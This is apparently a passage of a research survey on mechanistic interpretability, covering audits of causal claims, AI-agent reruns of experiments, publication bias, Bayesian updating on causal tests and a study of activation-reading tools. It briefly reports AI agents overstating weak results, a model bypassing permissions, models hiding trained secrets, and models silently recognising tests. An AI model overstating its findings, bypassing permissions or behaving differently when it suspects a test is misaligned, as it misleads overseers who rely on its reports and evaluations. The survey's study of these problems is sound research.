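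An audit of ten well-known papers found that none had a section on the assumptions needed for causal claims. Six discussed them informally and four not at all. Five papers treated a good score on some measure, such as a circuit's faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without explaining why the score would single out that mechanism. Three more did the same with caveats. The other two, by Makelov and colleagues and by Canby and colleagues, both studied how causal tests go wrong.

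Two people then coded 30 papers and again found no dedicated section on assumptions. But they worked from titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they would have missed any such section in the main text. The smaller audit is better evidence because its coder searched the main texts, though it had only one coder and Lin and Liu picked its ten papers by hand.

In the larger audit, Lin and Liu also found that between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers used a score in place of an argument, depending on how they settled disagreements between the coders. Under the stricter rule, all six papers on sparse autoencoders did this, but only two of the seven on activation patching did. Lin and Liu suggest that published criticism of patching has made its users more careful. The coders' agreement on how fully a paper disclosed its assumptions was only 0.26.

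At least one entry in the audit is doubtful. It lists Huang and colleagues' neuron study as assuming that single neurons are the right unit, although that study swapped groups of neurons. A paper can also test for dormant pathways without having a section on that assumption, so a missing section doesn't mean the evidence is missing.

### Rerunning the experiments

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, an AI system that examines a research report together with its code, reruns the experiments and fills in a checklist. They applied it to 30 pieces of interpretability research: ten attempts by AI agents to replicate published work, ten investigations of open questions by AI agents, and ten code repositories written by human researchers.

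Of the 30, 93% had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one failure of coherence, such as a conclusion that the results don't support. This doesn't mean that 93% of the findings were wrong. The reproducibility checklist has 11 items, which include whether the code runs and whether it contains redundant blocks. MechEvalAgent ran three times, and a failure in any run counted. If each check wrongly failed 5% of the time, independently of the others, the share of flawless projects with at least one failure would be

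$$1 - 0.95^{33} \approx 82\%$$

Checks on the code failed 60% of the time on average, while checks on the replication, such as whether it matched the original results, failed 13% of the time. Common causes were missing packages, errors in loading the model and activations with the wrong shape.

Some failures were more serious. An AI agent studying how models handle unanswerable questions proposed a circuit, but ablating it did only 0.73 times as much damage as a matched random ablation. Another agent concluded that its results strongly supported the gift circuit, although the circuit it tested retained −4.2% of the model's performance. A third reported a correlation of 0.66 for a circuit that predicts acronyms, while the rerun gave 0.72. The values differ because the agent had used only the first 20 examples.

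Most of the problems that Bai and colleagues describe in human-written repositories prevent others from checking the work. One repository lacked the code for its probes and its tests against attacks, and another contained a notebook that wouldn't open. Three of the researchers also reviewed the projects, with one reviewer per project, and found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these and reported 51 more.

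Reruns in other fields show how hard it is to tell whether a failure comes from the original finding or from the rerun. In *RECLAIM* (2026), the best AI agent reproduced 41% of machine learning papers with released code, data and weights, and mistakes by the agents caused most of the failures. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) tested 2,190 claims from 20 papers, many of them about cancer statistics, and reproduced 77.4%. Data problems explained 60% of the 420 clear failures, and the agent's errors explained 11%.

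How an audit counts reruns that never finish can reverse a comparison. *PaperDoctor* (2026) planned 167 reruns of results from papers at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, and 86 of results from papers written by AI.

| Papers | Planned reruns | Reruns that executed | Reruns that matched | Matches among executed | Matches among planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML | 167 | 132 | 19 | 14% | 11% |
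| Written by AI | 86 | 18 | 13 | 72% | 15% |

The AI-written papers look five times as reliable as the other group among reruns that executed, but about equally reliable among all planned reruns. Auditors of interpretability findings would also have to choose whether to count reruns that can't execute because code is missing or broken.

In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rerun 16 papers and scored how reliably the agents carried out the experiments. These scores compare research systems and don't give a survival rate for the papers' findings.

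### Repeating published circuit analyses

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the components of six published circuits and asked it to work out what each component does. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, could inspect attention patterns, apply the logit lens and run activation patching. Another language model then compared its descriptions with the published ones. The agent did fairly well but rarely matched the published accounts completely. A simpler system that interpreted a fixed set of results in one pass did about as well.

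This kind of agreement is weak confirmation, because Claude could list the heads in the gift circuit and their roles from memory, though it never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis. To test whether it was relying on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled data into the experimental results. Accuracy barely changed at first but dropped sharply once scrambled data made up more than 70% of the mixture. Claude therefore needed the experiments to some extent, but memory may have helped when the results were only partly scrambled.

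The papers weren't always right when the agent disagreed with them. Researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but the agent didn't find that pattern consistently. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label might still fit the gift sentences the original researchers chose it for, but it is a poor general description of the head.

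Haklay and colleagues also devised a causal check on how papers group heads by function. If two heads have the same function, giving one the other's weights should barely change the model's output. They did this for every pair of heads in five circuits and scored each grouping from −1 to 1. A positive score means heads are more interchangeable within their groups than between them. The published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, while random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18.

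All five published groupings beat a control, which is the closest these audits come to a survival rate. But five circuits are a small sample, and one of the scores is barely positive. The check also tests only whether heads belong together, so a group could pass even if its label is wrong.

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose guidelines for checking claims and a public platform for replications, criticisms and negative results. They haven't yet audited the literature. In their demonstration, a language model reads a toy explanation of the gift circuit and looks for evidence on ten points. The explanation passes on eight, but fails on whether the circuit reappears with other random seeds and whether the researchers explored ties when they removed components. Because the model only reads the text, a pass means that the explanation mentions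 suitable evidence, not that the evidence is sound.

Lan and colleagues also describe two peer-reviewed papers, from 2023 and 2024, that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper found that both were partly right and that their different methods had made the results hard to compare. Such disputes are to be expected when several explanations can fit one network. They are awkward to audit because scoring each paper as simply right or wrong would miss this possibility.

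### Which findings get published

Lan and colleagues point out that checking other people's work brings researchers little prestige, and that negative results often end up in forum comments or private messages. If findings that pass a causal test are easier to publish than findings that fail, the published survival rate will be too high. Let $s$ be the true rate, $p_{\text{pass}}$ the chance that a passing result gets published and $p_{\text{fail}}$ the chance for a failing one. The published rate $s'$ then satisfies

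$$\frac{s'}{1 - s'} = \frac{s}{1 - s} \times \frac{p_{\text{pass}}}{p_{\text{fail}}}$$

Suppose researchers test 100 correlational findings and 30 survive. If they publish 80% of the survivors and 20% of the failures, the literature contains 24 survivors and 14 failures, a survival rate of 63%. If they publish 20% of the survivors and 80% of the failures from the same tests on the same networks, it contains 6 survivors and 56 failures, a rate of 10%.

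Selection also happens before publication, because researchers choose which correlations to test and can choose among several causal tests. If a worthless finding has a 5% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has a 23% chance of passing at least one. A paper that reports only the successful test will look like ordinary support for the finding.

Researchers who set out to show the gap between correlation and causation have the opposite incentive, because a probe that reads a variable perfectly makes a better example if the network ignores that variable. Sharma and colleagues, for example, tested nesting depth on a task where choosing the right closing bracket doesn't require it. Such a task can help show that a network doesn't always use a variable that can be decoded from it, but not how often this happens. Usama and Chang were testing their own way of ranking layers, and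 nearly all of their models passed. These different aims may not have affected either result, since the methods differ too, but pooling such studies would average over their aims as well as their evidence.

A paper's conclusion is more convincing when its sample was selected in a way that favors the opposite result. The audit of neuron descriptions written by GPT-4 sampled only those with high scores, so their poor performance can't be due to a choice of weak descriptions.

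None of the audits estimates how much more likely a finding is to be published if it passes a causal test than if it fails. To estimate this, researchers would need a list of causal tests recorded before the results were known, so that they could count the tests that were never published.

### A sample free of both biases

To measure a survival rate without either bias, researchers would first define a population, such as every paper at certain conferences over three years that reports a probe, an attention pattern or a labelled feature. They would then draw papers at random, including those without a causal test. The people extracting the claims shouldn't know how any test turned out. As Xun did for steering, the researchers would fix the intervention, control and pass mark in advance and publish every result.

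For each claim, the researchers would reproduce the original correlation before intervening, so that broken code doesn't count as a failed causal test. They would also have to report the claims they couldn't run. Suppose 40 claims out of 100 can't be run, and 30 of the other 60 survive. The survival rate is 50% among the claims tested, but it could be anywhere from 30% to 70% for the whole sample. The true figure might well be near the lower end if researchers who release working code also tend to do more careful experiments.

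The sample would have to include many papers, not just many claims, because claims from the same paper tend to pass or fail together. In the audit of wording, the 95% interval would have run from about 46% to 61% if the 185 scored claims had been independent. The actual interval is wider, about what roughly 106 independent claims would give.

Even a random sample of papers would contain only correlations that someone thought worth publishing. Researchers can avoid this selection effect by sampling parts of a network directly, as Arad and colleagues did with random SAE features. The resulting survival rate also covers features nobody would have written about, so it doesn't estimate the rate for published findings and could be higher or lower.

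## How much confidence a new finding deserves

A researcher with a new correlational finding may want to estimate how likely it is to survive a causal test before running one, then update the estimate on the result. The survival rate of similar findings is a starting point. The table lists the main rates.

| Study and finding | Model | Unit | Pass mark | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
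| Elazar and colleagues: grammatical properties | BERT | Property | More damage than control | Random directions | 4 of 6 |
| Xun: steering along probe directions | Pythia, six sizes | Model at one checkpoint | Helps by at least 2 standard deviations | Random vectors of equal length | 1 of 48 |
| Jiang: erasing parity and permutations | Small networks | Task and network type | Loses at least 0.78 of accuracy above chance | Random directions | 9 of 10 |
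| Sharma and colleagues: bracket variables | Two-layer transformers | Variable | More damage than control | Random directions or attention links | 1 of 3 |
| Huang and colleagues: neuron descriptions | GPT-2 XL | Concept | More answers swapped than control | Random neurons | 1 of 4 |
| Arad and colleagues: SAE features | Gemma-2 2B and 9B | Random feature | Output score of at least 0.01 | None | About 40% |
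| *Decodability is Not Causality*: features in a truth probe | Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | Statement | Answer flips | Random features | 27% shared, 6% probe-only |
| Serrano and Smith: highest attention weight | Recurrent classifiers | Document | Decision changes | Random weight | At most 16% |
| Sabry and Belz: induction heads | Small transformers | Model | More damage than control | Random heads | 12 of 12 |
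| Usama and Chang: layers a system prompt changes most | 17 language models | Model | Effect larger by 0.01 | Layers it changes least | 16 of 17 |

An average of these results would mean very little, because they don't all count the same thing. Xun's row counts directions that passed, while the row for *Decodability is Not Causality* counts answers that changed when researchers removed one set of features, which measures the size of an effect. Some of the pass marks were also taken from the results afterwards. Jiang set no threshold, and 0.78 is the smallest of the nine large losses.

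Even among rows with pass counts, a pooled rate depends on how finely each study divided its experiment. The rows for Xun, for Usama and Chang, and for Sabry and Belz add up to 29 passes out of 77, or 38%. If Xun had tested four checkpoints of each model instead of eight, including the one that passed, the total would be 29 out of 53, or 55%.

Studies of the same models can disagree too. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, also used probes to steer Pythia checkpoints, but their variable was an association that the prompt had set up. At two model sizes, steering had a negligible benefit early in training and a larger one later, while Xun found no lasting benefit at any of six sizes. Steering towards the known right answer repaired many errors even at early checkpoints, so the early weakness may come partly from probes that chose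 the wrong answer to steer towards. The saved results aren't enough to distinguish this from a change in how the models respond to steering.

### Updating on a causal test

Bayes' rule shows how far a test result should change a belief. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before the test, that the network really uses what the researcher found. If the test has sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$, then

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)}, \qquad P(\text{true} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{(1-s)\pi}{(1-s)\pi + c(1-\pi)}$$

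Suppose the prior is 30% and both error rates are 20%, so $s = c = 0.8$. These inputs are only illustrative, since nobody has measured them for findings about language models. Out of 100 findings, 30 are true, and 24 of those pass. The other 70 are false, and 14 of those pass. So 24 of the 38 findings that pass are true, or about 63%. Of the 62 that fail, 6 are true, or about 10%.

The same reasoning can correct an observed survival rate for the test's errors. If a share $r$ of findings pass, the share that are true is

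$$\pi = \frac{r + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

If 35% of findings pass the same test, the implied share of true findings is 0.15 / 0.6 = 25%. Of every 100 findings, the 25 true ones produce 20 passes and the 75 false ones produce the other 15.

The next table changes one input at a time. The last column estimates the true rate from the observed rate, so it doesn't use the prior.

| Input changed | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure | True rate if 35% pass |
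|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 10% | 25% |
| Prior of 10% | 31% | 3% | 25% |
| Prior of 60% | 86% | 27% | 25% |
| Sensitivity of 0.5 | 52% | 21% | 50% |
| Sensitivity of 0.95 | 67% | 3% | 20% |
| Specificity of 0.5 | 41% | 15% | Impossible |
| Specificity of 0.95 | 87% | 8% | 40% |

The prior matters a great deal whether a finding passes or fails the test. After a pass, specificity matters more than sensitivity, so readers should look hardest at the control. After a failure, sensitivity matters more, so they should ask whether the intervention could have worked. One entry is impossible because a test that passes half of all false findings, and even more of the true ones, can't pass only 35% of findings overall.

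A steering test can miss effects that cancel out. In Jayabahu's truth-telling game, adding the same "truth" direction on every trial might make the model more truthful when the secret bit is 1 and less truthful when it is 0. Jayabahu therefore ran a version that chose the direction's sign based on the known bit. On trials where the bit was 0, neither sign made the model more truthful, which rules out cancellation on those trials but not on the others.

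### Choosing a reference class

The prior for a new finding should come from similar findings, and "findings from probes" is usually too broad a class because the kind of probe matters. In Chameleon-7B, the single-axis probe narrowed the search for a useful layer, but the unrestricted one didn't. Even a probe that succeeds only in certain layers can mislead. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* reports such a probe result in part of another model, BAGEL, where intervening along a single axis had no effect.

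The prior can also depend on how close the feature is to the output. Arad's rate of about 40% averages over early and later layers, and output scores in the early layers tended to be near zero. A claim that a labelled feature from an early layer promotes particular words therefore deserves a prior below 40%.

How a researcher selected a candidate can matter more than how convincing it looks. In GPT-2 XL, neurons chosen for their response to particular tokens had far larger effects than neurons chosen using GPT-4's descriptions. Within a selected group, a higher score may add little confidence. Among the 300 descriptions that Huang and colleagues audited, all with scores of at least 0.8, the correlation between score and accuracy on new sentences was −0.1. The narrow range of scores may explain some of this, but the result gives no reason to trust a description that scored 0.95 more than one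 that scored 0.82. Selective publication can also raise or lower the available survival rates.

A narrower class resembles the new finding more closely but contains fewer cases. For example, the class of logistic-regression directions tested with a small push at one layer contains little more than one study. It makes sense to try several plausible priors and see whether the decision changes. In the table above, a pass raises a prior of 10% to 31% and a prior of 60% to 86%. A researcher who would act differently at 31% than at 86% needs a better test first.

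### Tests that share a flaw

With $s = c = 0.8$, a pass multiplies the odds that a finding is true by $s/(1-c) = 4$, which raises a belief of 30% to 63%. Three passes with independent errors multiply the odds by 64, which raises the same belief to 96%. But if whatever misleads the test about a finding misleads it every time, as a dormant pathway could, the second and third passes add nothing and the belief stays at 63%.

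Failures can also share a flaw. When Jiang removed only the probe's direction, all ten combinations of task and network for parity and permutations lost little accuracy. Almost every removal had left the variable readable, so these results are not ten separate pieces of evidence that the networks don't use the variables.

An analysis choice shared across repeated runs can also make their results disagree. Jiang's probes for nesting depth were perfect at several neighbouring layers, so the "best" layer depended on how the analysis broke ties. In a four-layer Mamba, the third layer was chosen in some training runs and the fourth in others. Removing the probe's direction lowered relative accuracy by 12% to 14% in the third layer but had no effect in the fourth. Averaging over the runs would have made this difference look like random variation between networks.

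A second test is most useful when it can't go wrong in the same way as the first. Rerunning the same patch on new prompts guards against a lucky sample. Using a different intervention, or code that someone else wrote, guards against more kinds of error, such as artifacts of the patching method or bugs in the original code.

### Counting independent trials

Xun's 48 cells come from six models at eight checkpoints each. Successive checkpoints are the same network after a little more training, so their results tend to be similar. The four cells in which steering did harm come from only three models, two of them from the 2.8-billion-parameter model at steps 1,000 and 2,000. That model's z-scores at three consecutive later checkpoints were 0.75, 0.72 and 0.45.

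Treating checkpoints as separate trials can mean counting one network several times. Xun checked that every checkpoint's weights were different before using them, and found a widely copied version of the 2.8-billion-parameter model in which files labelled as different checkpoints were identical.

A common approximation for the number of independent results is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

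where $n$ is the number of results, $m$ is the number from each model and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same model. With a correlation of 0.5, the 48 cells are worth 48 / 4.5, or about 11 independent trials. With a correlation of 1 they are worth six.

One success in 48 independent trials would give a 95% interval for the survival rate of roughly 0% to 11%. Counting only the six fully trained models, none of which passed, gives 0% to 46%. Even six may overstate the number of independent trials, since the models share a design and training data.

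Test error widens the range further. Useless directions pass Xun's test about once in 44 tries, so its specificity is about 0.98. If its sensitivity is 0.8, an observed rate of 11% corresponds to a true rate of about 11%. If small pushes reduce the sensitivity to 0.2, the same observed rate corresponds to a true rate of about 50%.

Similarly, repeating an experiment within one model doesn't show how much the results would vary between models. *Decodability is Not Causality* reports five repeats on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, with different random seeds and resampled data. Removing the shared features flipped 10.5% of answers on average and removing the probe-only features flipped 5.9%, both with standard deviations below 2 percentage points. This is good evidence that removing the shared features has the larger effect in that model.

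### Certified interventional fidelity

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes a way to report sampling error for causal tests. Researchers first state which inputs and interventions their claim covers. They then score each test from 0 to 1 and estimate the average

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X, I) \sim \mathcal{D} \times \Pi}\big[Y(X, I)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the stated distribution of inputs, $\Pi$ is the stated distribution of interventions and $Y$ is the score.

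Researchers often look at their results while an experiment is running and stop when the results look convincing. An ordinary 95% interval doesn't allow for this, because each look is another chance to be misled. Asiaee uses a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals $C_n$ that satisfies

$$P(\theta \in C_n \text{ for every } n) \geq 1 - \delta$$

A researcher can therefore check after every test and stop once the lower limit exceeds the pass mark. If the researcher scans $K$ components and reports the best, the overall error allowance $\delta$ is split equally among them, leaving $\delta/K$ for each. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, an overall allowance of 5% leaves about 0.03% per head. Researchers may also test suspected failures more often, as long as they reweight the results to match the distribution they stated.

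In GPT-2 small's gift circuit, restoring 13 heads recovered 97% of the behaviour on average. Using a method that adapts to how much the scores vary, Asiaee needed 102 tests to establish that the average was at least 90%. A simpler method needed 1,875. Restoring only the three name-copying heads met the same 90% threshold after 110 tests, but those heads' clean outputs already included the effects of earlier heads.

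A certificate also depends on the interventions it covers. Asiaee reduced a layer of a digit classifier from 512 neurons to 256, then swapped matching activations between the original and reduced networks. The two networks agreed 99% of the time when each activation had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 69% of the time when the chance was 50%, so the reduced network would meet a 90% threshold only in the first case.

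Asiaee says that the method addresses estimation and can't show whether an explanation captures the right causal structure. More tests on the same prompts will narrow the interval around a pathway's effect whether the pathway is dormant or real. Certification therefore reduces sampling error but does little to reduce the systematic errors that lower a test's sensitivity and specificity.

### Detection, mechanism and control

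Whether a finding needs to survive a causal test depends on how it will be used. A probe that warns of deceptive answers has to predict deception on new data, which it can do by reading a variable the network never uses. A claim about mechanism needs evidence that the network normally uses the variable. A plan to steer the network needs evidence that the intervention changes behaviour as intended, though the intervention may work through a route the network doesn't normally take.

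Xun argues that probes can be used for detection long before they can be used to control a model's behavior. On held-out items, the probes' AUROC never fell below 0.982. That supports using them for detection on the study's four task families, but a detector in practice will be applied to other data. Jayabahu's truth probe, trained only on ally trials, failed on rival ones.

Sharma and colleagues tested two probes on their sentence task, in which a verb must agree with its subject and other nouns may come between them. On unfamiliar sentences, a probe for whether the subject was singular or plural was still at least 99% accurate, but a probe for the number of intervening nouns had squared errors about 13 times as large as those from always guessing the average. The correct verb form depends on whether the subject is singular or plural, not on how many nouns intervene. Perhaps variables that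 a network uses stay readable in more settings, which would make causal tests useful to people building detectors too, but one small experiment can't establish that.

A detector trained on activations should also do better than one trained on simpler evidence. Ravulapalli and Chadha trained one decoder on Pythia's final activations and another on its scores for the candidate answers. They tested both on mistakes the model made late in training and detected no advantage for the activations.

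### Predicting what drives a model's behaviour

In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic and in its fellows programme tested whether tools that read activations help to explain a model's behaviour (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026, *Would this change your answer?*). They built an automated system called CHIVE that looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses and edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after CHIVE renamed the parameters `a` and `b`.

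Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. A claim was true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and false if it had changed it by at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the original transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some conditions, it could also make up to five requests to one of three tools:

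- An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A *natural-language autoencoder* writes a description of an activation.
- A sparse autoencoder lists the active features, with their labels.

Claude's tools could only read activations. If it had been able to edit the prompt or patch the model, it could have run something close to the experiment it was supposed to predict. The table gives the AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma, including repeats with two other predictors.

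| Evidence available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's considerably worse. The same was true for a second target model, Qwen3-8B. Varying the number of requests and token positions changed Claude's AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004 relative to the transcript alone, so a large benefit at some other setting seems unlikely.

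The tools influenced Claude's answers, but helpful and misleading evidence roughly cancelled out. With the natural-language autoencoder, accuracy on false claims rose from 74% to 81%, while accuracy on true claims fell from 73% to 63%. In a sample of 479 true claims, the descriptions Claude requested explicitly stated the cause for only three. They contained at least one weaker clue for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. By itself, such a clue would raise a 30% belief that a claim is true to about 40%, whereas the illustrative causal test would raise it to 63%. Even the increase to 40% overstates the clue's value here, because the transcript usually contained the same information. Adding the clues to the transcript-only predictions raised AUROC by 0.001.

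The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier studies, where researchers trained a model to hide a secret or an unusual habit. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such training leaves concepts in the activations that appear nowhere in the prompt, which makes them easy to notice. Something in the prompt usually causes ordinary behaviour, and listing both the cause and the behaviour doesn't show that one leads to the other.

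These results matter for *system cards*, the documents in which developers report their tests of a new model. Anthropic's system cards use such tools to support statements like "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues point out that this statement is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions had it not viewed the bypass as legitimate, which is a causal claim. They recommend treating such claims as "suggestive evidence" and, where possible, checking them by changing the prompt or the activations. They also note that most case studies in system cards don't show what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone.

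The study didn't measure detection, so the tools may still be useful for detecting a state such as awareness of being tested. The behaviours it examined were also fairly simple, and each had a cause that researchers could check by editing the prompt. In a forum version of the post, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the researchers calls the study a fair test and the result a reason to trust the tools less, but expects interpretability to help most where behaviour alone can't settle the question. For example, a model might avoid causing serious harm only because it has silently recognised a test. Researchers can't easily write a realistic prompt that removes that suspicion, so they may have to intervene on the activations.
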